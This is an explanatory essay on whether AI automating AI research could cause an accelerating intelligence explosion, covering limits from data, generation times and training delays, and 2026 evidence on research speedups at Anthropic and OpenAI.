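In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that data shortages would slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating.

He isn't worried about the quantity of data. Developers have relied on rapidly growing amounts of it, but software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

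Data quality is more of a problem. So far, developers have mostly brought their data closer to the level of the best human work by removing bad web pages and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. But filtering can't produce anything better than the best data already collected. To go beyond human level, AI would have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which takes scarce compute.

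Davidson calls another problem the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written any of that. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. AI that matched human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. Developers could have AI write a large and varied set of examples, or find learning methods that need fewer of them, but either would take time and compute.

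Davidson expects these problems to slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, one month. If a lack of human data makes both steps 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster than the first. Davidson would be surprised if the data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

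The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. If the handicap grew by about a third with each doubling, it would cancel that acceleration. This could happen if the first inventions were similar enough to the transformer for human writing to remain useful, but later ones weren't. But better learning methods could shrink the handicap. Davidson also notes that data in many fields is already approaching the quality of the best human work. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

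The best objection, from a reader of the essay, is that acceleration may be difficult until AI can learn from about as few examples as people can. Researchers need "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and must keep updating it as the field changes. AI that learns slowly from new examples might have good taste about today's methods but not about the ones it has just invented.

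If so, the shortage of data could stop the acceleration from starting. Davidson partly agrees, writing that AI might speed up research for a while and then drop below human level when it reaches unfamiliar methods. That would be a fast-then-slow takeoff, at least until researchers found a way for AI to learn from less data. Davidson thinks there are many promising ways to do that. It is hard to judge how long they would take, because researchers still know little about how much AI relies on human writing for its research judgement.

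A shortage of data could also delay the start of takeoff. AI has plenty of computer code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates research taste. Davidson says developers may have to record researchers' screens, or build practice tasks for most parts of AI research, before AI can do all of it.

The essay also discusses a limit that it classes as a shortage of compute. Software progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some algorithms work better in larger training runs. That would halve r, and Davidson says it could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

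### The time each round takes

Even with enough chips and data, a better AI system can't do research until its developer has built it. The simple growth equation leaves out the time this takes, which is why it can imply a singularity, meaning infinitely many doublings by a fixed date. It can also overstate the speed of progress well before that date.

Ord replaces the continuous equation with separate rounds. If round n takes a time T_n, the first N rounds take

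T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N

He proves that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time, and software to keep improving without any upper limit. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, so software can't become infinitely good by any date, however much each round improves it.

For a singularity, the generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

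The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the explosive case in 1985. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest improvement loops affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains if the model stayed the same.

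If the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects takeoff to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. The growth rate climbs as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, it levels off as software approaches a limit, which might be far below the greatest intelligence possible.

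The steady fast phase depends on each round improving software by the same percentage. If r is below 1, the gains shrink with each round and the pace starts to fall before software is near its limits. Ord's paper therefore gives a reason why acceleration would end, but whether progress then continues at its new pace or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Takeoff can still be fast if there is a minimum generation time. With three-month generations, software improves 16-fold in a year if each generation doubles it, and 10,000-fold if each improves it tenfold. Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

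### Waiting for training runs

Training runs for leading models can last three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with the fastest part of Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation. Between months 14 and 17, software improves from 32 to 512 times its starting level. If each improvement required a three-month training run before it could be used, the researchers making the last discoveries would still be using a system designed before that 16-fold gain.

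Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a fixed delay D to the growth equation, so that research labour depends on how good software was D months ago:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t − D)]^λ

Here c and k are constants. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. But growth can still become extremely fast if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles every

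D · ln 2 / ln r

months. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, this is about 6.4 months. Once software is 100 times better than at the start, it would take about that long to become 10,000 times better, and another 6.4 months to become 100 million times better. A six-month delay would double these times.

The delay matters more at the beginning than in the long run. If we use Chan and colleagues' values, assume that software did not improve in the three months before the start, and solve the equation numerically, software becomes 500 times better after about 31 months, roughly twice as long as without the delay. By then, progress is about two and a half times as fast as at the start, compared with 11 times without the delay. Progress still accelerates, but much less suddenly, and other limits have longer to take effect.

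Some improvements, however, don't need a new training run. Developers can deploy better code for running models within days, and Li and colleagues' result doesn't cover systems that also have an immediate feedback loop. Such a loop could bring a quick burst of cheaper AI labour, though the improvements would probably run out soon.

Developers could also shorten training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, they can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. If training became 512 times more efficient (nine doublings) and a developer used half of those doublings to save time, a 90-day run would take four days, but the doublings used this way wouldn't improve the model. Davidson expects that a very fast explosion would require developers to use less compute in each training run, which would also make it harder to benefit from algorithms that work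 best at large scale.

Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If training runs got much shorter while each new model still improved as much on the last, that would suggest training time wasn't limiting progress.

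## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI already does much of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so some evidence on takeoff should be visible before full automation. The companies publish figures on four different quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes, how much more researchers get done, and how fast AI itself improves. People often treat these figures as if they all measured the same thing.

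| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code that AI writes at Anthropic | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Research and development that AI does at Anthropic with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Productivity that Anthropic's staff report, compared with working without AI | 4 times, March 2026 | 12 times, autumn 2026 |
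| Growth in benchmark scores at Anthropic, compared with the rate before October 2025 | 1 | 1.9 times, October 2026 |

Only the last row measures the pace of AI progress, which slightly less than doubled.

### A lot of code, a small speedup

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 30 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI then writes 90% of the code and the researcher spends two hours a week directing and checking it, the same work takes 32 hours, so the researcher is 1.25 times as productive.

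The company still has the same chips for experiments. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest, progress gets faster by a factor of

1.25^(1/3) ≈ 1.08

So AI writes nine-tenths of the code and research speeds up by 8%.

AI's share of the code can even rise without saving any time. If people write the same 1,000 lines as before, and AI adds 9,000 lines of minor tools that nobody would otherwise have written, its share is again 90%. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, citing low-value code that is easy to produce as the reason.

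Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that on standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. The result depends on the weight given to code in the researcher's output. If the weight is one-third, eight times the code doubles output, but if it is one-tenth, output rises by only 23%.

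### Completed tasks

The 26% figure for Anthropic, which Chan and colleagues cite, is closer to what matters for takeoff because it covers whole pieces of work. If that work would have taken 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the researchers can do everything

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The same formula gives 1.01 for March, so the change over five months was large.

OpenAI's figure is harder to convert, because agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes, and the researcher has to do the whole task if the agent fails. With a success rate of p, the average time in hours is

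0.75 + 3 × (1 − p)

At March's 23% success rate, this comes to slightly more than three hours, so using the agent wastes time. At October's 46%, it is about 2.4 hours, so the work goes 1.27 times as fast. The gain is much bigger for monitoring training runs, where the success rate is 79%, but there is no gain for code that serves models, where it is 25%. A steady rise in success rates can therefore have almost no effect on research for a while before it starts to have a large effect.

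Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful agents' code is. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. These were public projects, whose maintainers may be more demanding than a researcher who needs a script for one experiment.

AI does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

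Anthropic also had agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

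There is less evidence about how well AI chooses what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The results show that newer models are improving at a skill whose absence Lambert expects to hold research back. They can't establish that models have better research judgement than people, because Anthropic only picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

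### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure is the median answer from 130 research staff in March 2026, and the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

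People are poor judges of how much AI has sped up research. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research that found such answers badly calibrated. An outside estimate from earlier in 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI*, was far lower, putting the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later.

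Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast AI is progressing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if everybody at a company worked about five times as fast. It says the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is about eight times. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. The table turns each guess into a simple power law.

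| Productivity needed to double the pace | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive | Pace if they are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

So a 12-fold gain in productivity and a doubling of the pace can both be true. A labour weight of one-third also implies the middle row, but this only weakly supports that weight, because the 12-fold figure is probably too high.

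### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace directly by having the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

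The main public evidence for how much AI has sped up AI research is a 1.9-fold speedup in the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

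METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This gives a rough research speedup. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. If software accounts for all AI progress, the research speedup is

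2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

If growing compute supplied half of the old pace and still supplies the same amount, software progress is now 1.5 and would have been 0.7 without AI, a speedup of about 2.1 times. Either figure is large enough to count against the view that costly inference would keep AI's effect on research negligible, but neither shows yet whether the effect will last.

A new training method can also double the measured pace of AI progress on some tests, without automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 onwards, around when reasoning models arrived. AI was doing very little research then. One of the other measures it checked, based on a test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

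METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But METR wasn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as new information came in, according to the findings Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

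Almost all the data on research automation come from developers, which choose what to measure and publish. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out much of what the company knew.

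Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Crossing it doesn't mean progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues tried to locate that second threshold, and Chan and colleagues think AI's productivity gains were still short of it in September, but probably approaching it.

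### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI measures progress in a different way. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, shows how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is

−ln p

and developers average this over many tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 40%. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics was at about 0.76, or 47%.

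Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a gradual slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

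Pachocki attributes most of this change to long-term research and investment in compute and only a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. It would therefore be wrong to call the change a sevenfold research speedup.

The old trend was also unusually slow. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve automated research, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare compute. gw criticises METR for leaving this possibility out.

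If gw is right, the recent fall in loss should be averaged over the stalled years too. Nine months at 0.156 a year lowers the loss by about 0.12. Averaged over those nine months and the two years before them, the fall is about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

Part of the break could be an artefact. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord is concerned about how OpenAI measured loss, and the published figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are 10% longer, an equally good model has about 10% more loss per token, since each token contains more text to predict. That could hide progress in the flat years and make the later fall look more sudden.

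Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with OpenAI's loss breaking from its trend while two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, a better base model might gain less from long reasoning than its predecessor did, which would keep its overall ability on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its main research.

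### Algorithms without much more training compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute.

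This makes the software-only path more believable. Anthropic's recent gains can't have come mainly from using old discoveries in ever larger training runs, which was the source of much of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues studied. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company can use far more of it on experiments than on the final training run. Anthropic's progress therefore doesn't show what would happen if its total compute stopped growing.

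The same post warns that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better training methods. So a slowdown in one stage of training might not slow AI progress overall.

### Why a burst and a lasting acceleration look alike

On every view except the slowest, progress speeds up while people are still handing work over to AI. Raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% would raise the maximum speedup from 1.35 to 2 under the formula for completed tasks, whatever the returns to research (r). Those returns become visible only later, when AI's share has stopped rising and the pace depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

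Even if AI research sped up abruptly, it would be hard to tell for months whether the speedup was fading or building. Suppose the pace of software progress suddenly doubles, so that the first doubling of efficiency takes 2.25 months instead of 4.5. Each later doubling could take 23% longer than the one before, as in the earlier example of a burst, or 13% less time, as would happen if λ exceeded β by 0.2. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure of seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tripling of efficiency, a doubling adds about 4.4 points.

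| Months since the jump | Doublings in a burst | Doublings in a lasting acceleration | Difference on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 points |
| 6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3 points |
| 12 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 20 points |

Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from about 2.4 points below its score to 4.4 points above. The two paths would therefore be very hard to tell apart after three months, and still hard after six. After a year the difference would be obvious if nothing else had changed.

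Much else changed at Anthropic during the year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This fits the data about as well as METR's line, which rises by 29 points a year. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, dprkay's line rises by about 25 points a year after the jump. With a jump of four points, the two lines would meet after one year and be only four points apart a year later. However, METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in the growth rate afterwards.

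The three views disagree more clearly about 2027. If expensive inference is the main constraint, the pace should stay near its present level unless developers keep increasing what they spend on AI labour. At OpenAI, that spending had already reached $2,400 a day for the median researcher. On the accelerating view, the pace should soon pass three or four times the old rate and keep climbing after AI's share of the work levels off. Cotra's simple extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. If takeoff is fast and then slow, the pace could also reach three or four times the old rate, but would then fall while AI was still doing most of the research.

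Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining discoveries could conceivably come as soon as 2027, while gw's explanation suggests that loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored research. But a flatter loss curve wouldn't prove that AI progress had slowed. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss must level off somewhere above zero, and Pachocki expects small reductions near that floor to bring larger gains in ability. To recognise a real slowdown, outsiders would need capability scores for unreleased models and figures for the compute and AI labour used to develop them.
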